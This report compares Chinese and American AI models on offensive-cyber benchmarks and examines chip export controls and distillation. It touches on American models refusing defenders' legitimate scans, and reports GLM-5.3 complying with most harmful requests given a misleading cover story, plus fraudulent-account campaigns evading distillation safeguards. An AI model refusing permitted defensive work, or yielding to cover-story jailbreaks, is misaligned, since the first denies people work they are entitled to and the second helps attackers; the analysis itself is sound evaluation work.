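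Neither benchmark measures whether a model can find a flaw that nobody has described, although Z.ai presents its CyberGym score as a result in vulnerability discovery. CyberGym is closer to a test of reproducing reported bugs. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, designed ExploitBench partly in answer to this kind of test. Kummer's *ExploitBench* summarises their argument that testers should ask how far a model gets towards a full exploit, because a crash is only the start. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit, Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a smaller relative gap than on ExploitGym.

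A rough calculation suggests that the two models' similar scores on CyberGym are not mainly due to the test being too easy. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) were 2.9 times GLM-5.3's. With the same advantage on CyberGym, it would have scored about 94%, ten points more than it did. So GLM-5.3 seems to be relatively better at triggering flaws than at exploiting them, unless the two companies ran the tests very differently. That is possible, because Z.ai names only three Chinese models among those it ran on ExploitGym itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol's figures probably come from elsewhere.

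Training may explain some of this. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, which Axios reported included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer can easily generate practice tasks that resemble CyberGym, because a computer can check whether a program crashed. But the practice cannot have been limited to crashes, because GLM-5.3 also solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier and solved only 39 in six hours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7.5 times as many as GLM-5.2 and 2.3 times as many as GLM-5.3. Z.ai is catching up fastest on exploits, though the gap there is still wide.

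### Planted flaws and real software

In most tests that suggest parity, someone had planted a flaw or already knew where one was. The model therefore didn't have to search through code that might contain nothing useful, and often didn't have to get past defences either.

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5.6 Sol on both kinds of task. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved each of the 22 medium and hard "Atomic" tasks at least once. Each of these tasks has a single, well-defined objective. The model also solved seven of 11 multi-stage scenarios. In FrontierCyber, Irregular's newest suite, the targets are current commercial and open-source products with their normal defences, no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. The model solved 19 of the 197 challenges in that suite, just under 10%. A tester who used only the Atomic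 tasks would therefore have judged the model far more capable than one who used only FrontierCyber.

Hints have a similar effect. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. The best, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool, exploited 16.1% of the web flaws and completed 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, such as which pages were vulnerable, the figures rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. The systems often missed hidden parts of an application and set off traps meant to expose intruders.

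A Security also used web applications with defences such as filters and rate limits, but it gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate. That probably explains much of the gap between its 93% and Fudan's 16%, though the two teams also tested different models. A lead tells a model where to look, so A Security's result shows that DeepSeek's model can confirm and exploit flaws when it is given good leads.

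AISI's Zero Energy range differs most from A Security's test because AISI planted no route through it. According to Help Net Security, the OpenAI models that solved it formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on any earlier range.

### Saturated tests

The 22 Atomic tasks also show saturation, which occurs when the best models solve so much of a test that it no longer separates them. GPT-5.5 had solved all 22 before GPT-5.6 Sol did. On Irregular's network tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 98%, although Irregular judged GPT-5.6 Sol slightly stronger overall. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index warned that tests intended to last for years saturate within months, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

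Tests that are too easy or too hard can hide a large difference in ability. On CAISI's ability scale, a 400-point advantage raises a model's success rate from 50% to 91% on tasks of medium difficulty, but only from 95% to 99.5% on easy ones. If the weaker model solves 1% of very hard tasks, the stronger solves about 9%, and both might easily score zero on a test of 20 such tasks.

Scores from small tests are also imprecise. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), models reproduce and repair flaws in open-source code. The November version has 116 tasks, so a score of around 75% with one attempt per task has a standard error of about four points. The twenty best models scored between 72% and 80%. They included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 73.7% and GLM-5.3 at 72.1%, but also GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, at 76.3%. CyberBench cannot reliably rank these models, and similar scores on it are weak evidence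 that any two of them are equally capable.

### Scaffolds and budgets

The software around a model can change its score more than a new model version does. Several companies have run Z.ai's models on CyberGym inside their own systems.

| Model | Who ran it | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's own figure | 77.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) | 84.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | NSFOCUS, a security company | 93.6% |
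| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own figure | 84.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | NSFOCUS | 95.0% |

A high CyberGym score may be weak evidence of a model's ability, because the system around the model also affects the score. GLM-5.2 gained 16 points when run in NSFOCUS's system, while upgrading the model in that system to GLM-5.3 added only 1.4. TrendAI used its own system to score more than 12 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that 30% of its proofs did not call a language model. The rules also varied. Z.ai restricted its model to a short list of websites, whereas Tencent did not block internet access and relied on instructions and a review of the successful runs.

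Scaffolds helped American models on Semgrep's test as well. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in a general programming tool and 61% inside Semgrep's product, which lists an application's entry points and directs the model to each. A comparison will favour whichever model, Chinese or American, has the better scaffold. Vincenzo Iozzo concluded in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that a good scaffold closes most of the gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Opus in finding bugs, though the open models trailed on harder programs. His comparison predates the strongest American models, which would gain from the same scaffold.

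A test's time limit also affects the gap. When Z.ai raised the limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six, GLM-5.3 solved 24% more tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 36% more, which widened the gap between them. Z.ai converted time into tokens at each model's usual speed, which it put at 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore produce almost three times as much text in the same six hours, so part of its lead over Kimi K3 (130 tasks to 70) comes from its speed.

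Testers may also get less out of open-weight models than an attacker would. AISI did not tune its set-up for them, whereas a criminal group that relies on one model has good reason to. Hosting problems can also lower a model's score. A Security had to move DeepSeek's model to a different provider after earlier runs had fallen back heavily to alternatives, and a tester who missed such a problem would have underrated the model. Standard tests also leave out combinations of models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker than Z.ai's GLM-5.1 across ten trial break-ins, but their approaches differed enough that the two together did better than either alone. Weak elicitation of this kind makes the measured gap too wide, but it probably cannot explain a difference as large as Irregular's, where GLM-5.3 solved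 three of 13 scenarios.

### Refusals

Refusals by public American models bias the comparison in favour of Chinese ones. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure on CyberBench, where GPT-6 Astra scored 41.1%, 33 points below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Astra spent only about four minutes on each test, compared with nearly 14 for DeepSeek's model, which suggests that Astra refused many of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.3% on CyberBench but did not solve the Zero Energy range, which Astra did.

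Claude Opus 5.5 provides a cleaner comparison, because Vals tested it with and without the label "CVP", which presumably stands for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The public version scored 55.4% and the labelled version scored 74.6%. The model is the same, so the 19-point difference comes from access. A Chinese model could therefore beat the public version of Opus 5.5 but still trail the version that approved defenders use.

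Refusals put defenders without special access at a disadvantage, as well as distorting measurements. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused when its author asked them to scan his team's own software. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after American models declined to help. Chinese models refuse less. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 rejected openly harmful requests but complied with 64% of them when they came with a misleading cover story, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. These findings concern who can get useful help today, and do not show that the Chinese models are as capable as the restricted American ones.

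### Code recalled from training

A model may also find a flaw because it remembers the code. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and reviewed how it did so. Pogorelec reported that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. In some runs the remembered code gave the model its first clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so at most about 80% of these successes depended on memory.

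Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so correcting for it would also lower American scores, though nobody has measured by how much. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 suggests that the correction may be larger for Chinese models. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI created itself and that no model could have seen in training (CAISI). This is a single result on general programming, so it does not establish a pattern for cyber tasks.

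This objection doesn't apply to every parity result. A Security generated its web applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them. Semgrep used real open-source code, but checked for gaming on its most complex repository and found none (*Grounded or Gamed?*). The objection applies more to CyberGym, because its flaws are old, public and already fixed, so any developer can train on the repaired code.

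### The price of an attempt

Several of these tests also compared costs, and the Chinese models were usually much cheaper than the leading American ones. In Vals AI's networks, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. In A Security's test, each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $31.85 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the cost of finding leads.

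Among Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's are cheap. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 per flaw in A Security's test, more than Gemini 3.8 Flash at $9.54. On CyberBench it cost $2.69 per test, twice as much as GPT-6 Sol, which scored higher. Some small American models are as cheap as any Chinese model. In Semgrep's August test, GPT-5.6 Luna had twice GLM-5.3's F1 score and cost $0.08 per real flaw, compared with $0.15 for GLM-5.3. Attackers who want to save money could often do as well with a cheap closed model as with an open-weight one. They are more likely to be drawn to open-weight models because no company can watch what they do or cut them off.

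### Which results bear on a restricted model

Most of the parity results come from tests that included no restricted models. Vals AI's network test is the main exception, but it probably did not include OpenAI's strongest cyber model. The Geek calls the model tested OpenAI's most advanced for cyber work, but Mediafax names it GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which suggests it is the general model GPT-6 Sol with lighter safeguards. OpenAI had released the specialised GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Daybreak Red customers. The difference matters because OpenAI found its earlier Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, better than GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access at finding serious zero-days and judging their severity. On CyberBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (73.7%) scored about the same as Daybreak Blue (73.0%) and Opus 5.5 under the CVP label (74.6%), but that benchmark covers reproducing and repairing flaws, not building exploits.

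The evidence on Mythos Preview comes mainly from AISI's ranges and from ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 nearly equalled it in Anthropic's test. Some evidence therefore suggests that a Chinese model has reached the April level, but it comes from one benchmark of 41 flaws in one program. There is little evidence that Chinese models have matched the restricted models of the autumn.

To settle the first claim, testers would have to run GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, both without safeguards, on exploit tasks in several kinds of real software with normal defences on. The flaws should have become public only after both models finished training, and only complete exploits should count. Each model would need the same token budget, the best scaffold the testers could build for it, and enough attempts to separate a real difference from luck. Zero Energy would not work because both models would probably fail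 it and appear equal.

FrontierCyber is closer to the right difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved about a tenth of it. Irregular has already run GLM-5.2 on it, and its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was strongest on the well-defined Atomic tasks, as expected if the real gap is in open-ended work. Zero Energy is the better test of the second claim. A Chinese model that solved it repeatedly from the same starting position would have done something that no American model AISI tested could do before GPT-6 Astra. AISI and CAISI are best placed to run either comparison, because they can test American models with the safeguards off and have no model to sell.

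## How far rivals depend on American chips and model outputs

The best Chinese models trail the American frontier by four to seven months on most independent tests. Their developers train them largely on chips that American companies design, and American companies and officials accuse the developers of also training on outputs from Claude and GPT. In the autumn of 2026 the US government tightened its chip rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy, so the lag may grow. How much it grows depends on how much the chips and the model outputs each contribute to Chinese progress, and outsiders can estimate the contribution of chips better.

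### What developers use computing power for

A developer trains a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge and occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the model may learn by imitating good solutions or by reinforcement, in which the developer rewards successful attempts at problems that a computer can check.

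According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of an AI company's compute goes on experiments, such as checking whether a new method still works at a larger scale, rather than on final training runs. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Compute has also shifted from pre-training towards post-training. SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimates that pre-training made up 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that this will fall to 7% by late 2026.

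Reinforcement learning takes especially large amounts of compute for long cyber tasks. The model being trained must produce every attempt itself, and this generation takes most of the compute, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* If a model solves a short capture-the-flag task in half its attempts and uses 2.5 million tokens on each attempt, the developer gets one success for every five million tokens. On a range like The Last Ones, an attempt can use 100 million tokens, and Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten. At that rate one success takes a billion tokens, 200 times as many. Rewarding each completed step can reduce the compute needed, but the runs are still slow, and somebody has to build the practice networks first. A shortage of chips may therefore be one reason Chinese models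 do worse on ranges than on short tasks, though nobody has isolated its effect.

### The size of the gap in chips

80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after a 2022 Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. China as a whole had about two million by then, a figure inferred from Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips and their share of the country's total.

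Export controls are only part of the reason Chinese AI companies, particularly the start-ups, are short of compute. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also attributes the shortage to limited capital. 80,000 Hours says China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Chinese developers would therefore still have less compute than American ones if Washington lifted every restriction, though probably not 16 times less.

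### How American chips reach Chinese developers

Some American chips reach China legally. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began to judge each application on its merits (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing then told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying H200s, to protect China's own chip industry. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards, which fall just under the export limits.

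Smugglers also bring chips into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the rest of China's stock is as large as the median estimate implies, the smuggled share could be from 18% to 55%. Trade records give the estimate some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

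Renting is the biggest channel for access to American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Until November 2026, American rules required a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the shipment went, and BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this in guidance dated 31 May. Such a company could still rent chips owned by others. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) uses a cluster in Norway, and most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. They brought their training data in suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and planned to fly home with the trained model.

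### The November rule on rented chips

In mid-November BIS (2026) issued a rule to close this channel, effective 19 November. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres count as one. Chips already installed can come under the rule if the operator later starts renting them out in this way.

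The rule requires a licence but does not ban the trade, the law firm Katten notes in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the recipient is an American company. Operators that already rented out this much capacity have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case.

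The limit is low for a company that wants to train a flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, equates it to about 750 H100s. The limit's unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, the limit of 12 million units is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model of January 2025 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If a company gets 40% of peak speed, it would need about five months to repeat that run within the limit, and today's flagship runs are much larger. Experiments and some post-training would still fit. A company might also rent smaller amounts from several unlinked data centres, which would help generate attempts for reinforcement learning but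 would hardly help with one large pre-training run.

According to Reuters' sources, the rule could delay releases from Z.ai and Moonshot, the two companies whose models have led the open-weight tests. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), in November, but missed that date partly because defences against distillation had become more effective. One source thought the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. If it loses overseas access entirely, it expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, and a source expected Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. The sources are anonymous, and Z.ai did not comment.

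Z.ai may have found a way around the shortage of chips for large pre-training runs. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets the model perform like one three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, the shortage will matter less than the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, so a K4 in early 2027 would mean that it either kept its overseas access or needed less of it than its staff feared.

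There is some evidence that enforcement reduces the flow of chips to China. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. That figure does not measure how many chips took another route.

### Huawei's chips as a substitute

The main Chinese alternative to American chips comes from Huawei. David Feith, who favours tighter controls, writes in a Hudson Institute publication that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. He adds that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Developers can partly compensate by connecting more chips, and China has the electricity to run them. But Huawei's chips also need fast memory.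 Chinese factories cannot make enough of it, and American rules have barred its export to China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

Training is the hardest test for these chips because thousands of them must work together for weeks without a failure that stops the run. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can do this. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on such systems, while Moonshot, according to Reuters, only plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The new rule should therefore hurt Moonshot more than the other two.

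Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the real benchmark would be how well Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips perform. He expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks switching to domestic hardware could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American restrictions. An independent cyber evaluation of a large model trained only on Huawei chips would do much to show how much Chinese developers still need Nvidia.

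### Why so few chips have meant so short a lag

Despite a sixteenfold disadvantage, Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's general index, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

Capability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds a similar amount of progress. A sixteenfold gap in compute is four doublings. If that gap alone would put China 13 months behind, as in the estimate that 80,000 Hours reports, each doubling accounts for 3.25 months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. That is two doublings, which would cut the lag to 6.5 months, the same lag that 80,000 Hours measures. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute may have derived the fourfold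 figure from the gap itself, in which case the figures would match whatever the true cause.

Copying ideas that a leader has shown to work can also help rivals catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis found that open-source developers took half as long to catch up with the first closed model of each generation as they had with the previous generation. Epoch doubts that copying ideas can offset a tenfold gap in compute, because American companies can copy Chinese ideas too, and a company that understands a new method immediately still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

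Chinese developers also spend less of their compute on customers. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, by Epoch's estimate. A company with few users can put more of its chips into training, and the chip shortage then causes slow service. In 2025, Moonshot had to answer complaints that Kimi K2 was very slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Publishing a model's weights helps, since other companies can then run it on their own chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* similarly concludes that the chip controls have not prevented competitive Chinese models but may make it harder for Chinese companies to deploy them at scale.

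This advantage may be shrinking for cyber skills. Reinforcement learning and long test runs consist mostly of running the model, which Chinese companies have learned to do with less computing power. Epoch wrote in April that the overall compute gap had probably not changed much, but gave reasons to expect it to grow over the next two or three years. It also quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying the truth might be that "the gap is actually widening". Two months later, Tang promised a quick answer to Fable 5.

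### What distillation transfers

Distillation, in its original technical sense, trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. American companies do not show customers the full set of probabilities, so Chinese developers can instead collect the models' answers and train on them as synthetic data, as Lambert explains.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours action against the practice, describes four ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one. A developer can use the stronger model to write new training problems and solutions, to supply the step-by-step reasoning behind its answers, to clean errors out of existing data, or to grade the weaker model's attempts. Grading could matter a great deal for long tasks, because it takes a capable model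 to judge whether a large software project has succeeded. American companies hide much of their models' reasoning for fear of distillation, though people still find ways to make models reveal it.

Distillation can have large effects with little data. Epoch notes that about four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. However, a smaller model trained this way gains only part of the original model's ability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with nearly the same number of active parameters scored 72.6% and the smallest distilled model scored 28.9%. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company approach broad frontier ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

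Distillation cannot replace the trial and error of reinforcement learning, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. A developer who collected a thousand successful attacks on simulated networks would have good examples to start from but would still need chips to let the model practise.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that American AI companies founded, points out that copying a model's skills does not copy its developer's safeguards. A model trained to imitate Claude's programming does not get Anthropic's classifiers. A distilled model can therefore be weaker than the model it imitates and still give an attacker more help.

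### The accusations and the replies

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, while DeepSeek's would have had a negligible effect. A Chinese account, Fudan University (2026), notes that Anthropic used the same announcement to defend American chip controls.

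In a memorandum on 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", and promised to help American companies defend themselves. But it described the resulting models as inferior copies that seem comparable only on selected benchmarks. If the copies are poor, distillation cannot explain much of any real narrowing of the gap.

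By September, Anthropic had reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. At Lambert's rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would total two to five trillion tokens. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone. OpenAI made a similar accusation against people it associated with Moonshot.

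Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains. In July it told China's National Business Daily that they came from original changes to the model's architecture. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu that month. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert agrees that distillation is standard throughout the industry, but argues that getting round a company's limits to reach hidden reasoning would be better called "jailbreaking" or "abuse".

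Chinese researchers train models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found the practice spreading from universities into industry. In one published case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. They warned that relying too heavily on the method could leave Chinese developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Published cases like this one are small and provide little evidence of how Z.ai or Moonshot trained their flagship models.

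### How much of the progress is copying

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

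The most specific cyber argument that rivals train on American model outputs is based on Kimi K3, which did well on general benchmarks but far worse than the leading American models at building exploits. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so those answers would contain few exploits and the model would not learn to write them. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those safeguards off, so they measured skills that a developer training on the models' outputs could hardly have copied.

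Distillation fits the scores, but so does the simpler explanation that Chinese models lagged behind American ones. American models improved sharply at exploit development in April, and the Claude models of the winter were poor at it too. A Chinese model that matched the February frontier in every skill would have shown the same weakness without copying anything. CNAS makes a related point about general benchmarks, where Chinese models do better on software and science tasks than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could a decision to spend scarce resources on the skills customers pay for.

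Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further and accused Moonshot of distilling Fable specifically. Fable probably didn't contribute much to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Foreign users had access to Fable for only three days before the June order and regained it when the order ended on 30 June, so Moonshot had at most about 19 days to query it before the release. Moonshot could have collected answers quickly, since MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release, according to CNAS. But Moonshot would also have had to train on the answers and test the result. If Moonshot did use Claude outputs, they more likely came from older models.

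Noah Lebovic's tests count against the White House's description of distilled models as inferior. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.1, which critics allege Z.ai distilled from Opus 4.6. Lebovic used ten trial break-ins based on flaws that he and his colleagues had found, including an account takeover at a large American bank. The flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised them. GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better overall than Opus 4.6. A small Qwen model that can run on a laptop when compressed also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.1.

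Lebovic's test had only ten scenarios, and refusals may have held Opus 4.6 back, but the result still shows that a model can outperform its alleged teacher on real flaws. Distillation may still have mattered, because a good student model can add its own training to what it copied. Lambert gives the American example of Claude Sonnet, which he believes once overtook the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

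DeepSeek is better evidence against dependence. Anthropic attributed fewer than 2% of February's exchanges to it, yet its V4 Pro, released two months later, was only five months behind on AISI's narrow tasks. Either DeepSeek managed without much help from Claude, or it collected answers from other American models, or it trained on Chinese models that had already been trained on such answers. CNAS expects this indirect copying because nothing stops Chinese companies from distilling one another's open-weight models.

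Cleanly measuring how much distillation helps would require a developer to train the same model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and that training runs of this size cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments would be cheaper, but their results might not carry over to the largest models or to tasks that take millions of tokens. For cyber skills, a university could train one copy of an open-weight model on a stronger model's exploit transcripts and another on the same amount of its own practice, then compare how well the two write complete exploits for recent flaws.

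### Whether withholding a model slows its imitators

If Chinese developers do rely on American outputs, restricting a model should delay them as well as keep it from criminals. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Epoch argued that frontier companies could reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make it harder for followers to keep up by distillation.

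Reuters' sources reported that safeguards against distillation had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. In October, Anthropic described its latest measures for detecting and blocking suspected distillation. According to CNAS, such defences can use what an account asks, who seems to own it, where its traffic comes from and how it behaves over time. Their weak points lie outside the developer's own service. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon promises not to share their requests with Anthropic. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts in parallel.

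One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. A defence that only one company adopts mostly changes which American model a rival copies. Lambert thinks completely blocking distillation is almost impossible for any company that sells API access to its best models.

Cyber restrictions are a special case because they withhold only a small part of what a model can do. Once Fable 5 was on sale, anyone who could get round the ban on Chinese users had access to its ordinary programming answers, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general coding skill.

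GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of whether the remaining restriction, withholding exploit transcripts, works. Anthropic found that it built complete exploits on ExploitBench nearly as often as Mythos Preview, which had been released five months earlier and which hardly anybody outside the partner programme could query. Z.ai could conceivably have tricked an American model into writing exploits, but GLM-5.3 more likely learned much of the skill in post-training, which included practice on cyber tasks. If so, withholding the transcripts at most delayed a match on that benchmark.

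A proper test would compare each new Chinese model's lag in ordinary programming, where American companies sell model outputs, with its lag in exploit development, where they block them. If withholding outputs works, the exploit lag should stay longer and should not shrink when the programming lag does. Z.ai's two releases last summer did not fully fit this pattern, because GLM-5.3 gained a lot of ground in exploit development, though it remained far behind there.

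### A lag of nine months

In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, 27 November), Ahmed (2026) forecast that limits on rented chips and defences against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. He started from Mozilla's estimate of a three-to-six-month lag. The forecast is a journalist's judgement about AI models in general.

The table uses the rule of thumb from the chip estimates, 3.25 months per doubling of compute, to show what would have to happen for him to be right. It starts from the present lag of 6.5 months and changes one or both inputs.

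| Assumption | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Present chips, with distillation worth four times as many | 6.5 |
| Chinese developers lose a third of their compute | 8.4 |
| Distillation is worth only twice as many chips | 9.8 |
| Both of these changes | 11.7 |
| No distillation at all, with present chips | 13.0 |

A nine-month lag corresponds to losing about two-fifths of effective compute. A loss that large is plausible for Moonshot if it loses its rented chips, but less plausible for Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have more domestic hardware. The calculation depends on weak figures, above all the fourfold value of distillation. It also assumes the compute is lost all at once, whereas BIS may grant licences and Chinese companies keep the chips they already have.

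Slower releases would add to the lag even if each new model were as good as expected. Suppose a company's model is five months behind at release. If the next one follows six months later, the company is eleven months behind just before that release and eight months behind on average. If the next one takes a year, the average rises to eleven months. Other Chinese companies' releases fill some of the gaps, so China's average lag would rise by less than three months.

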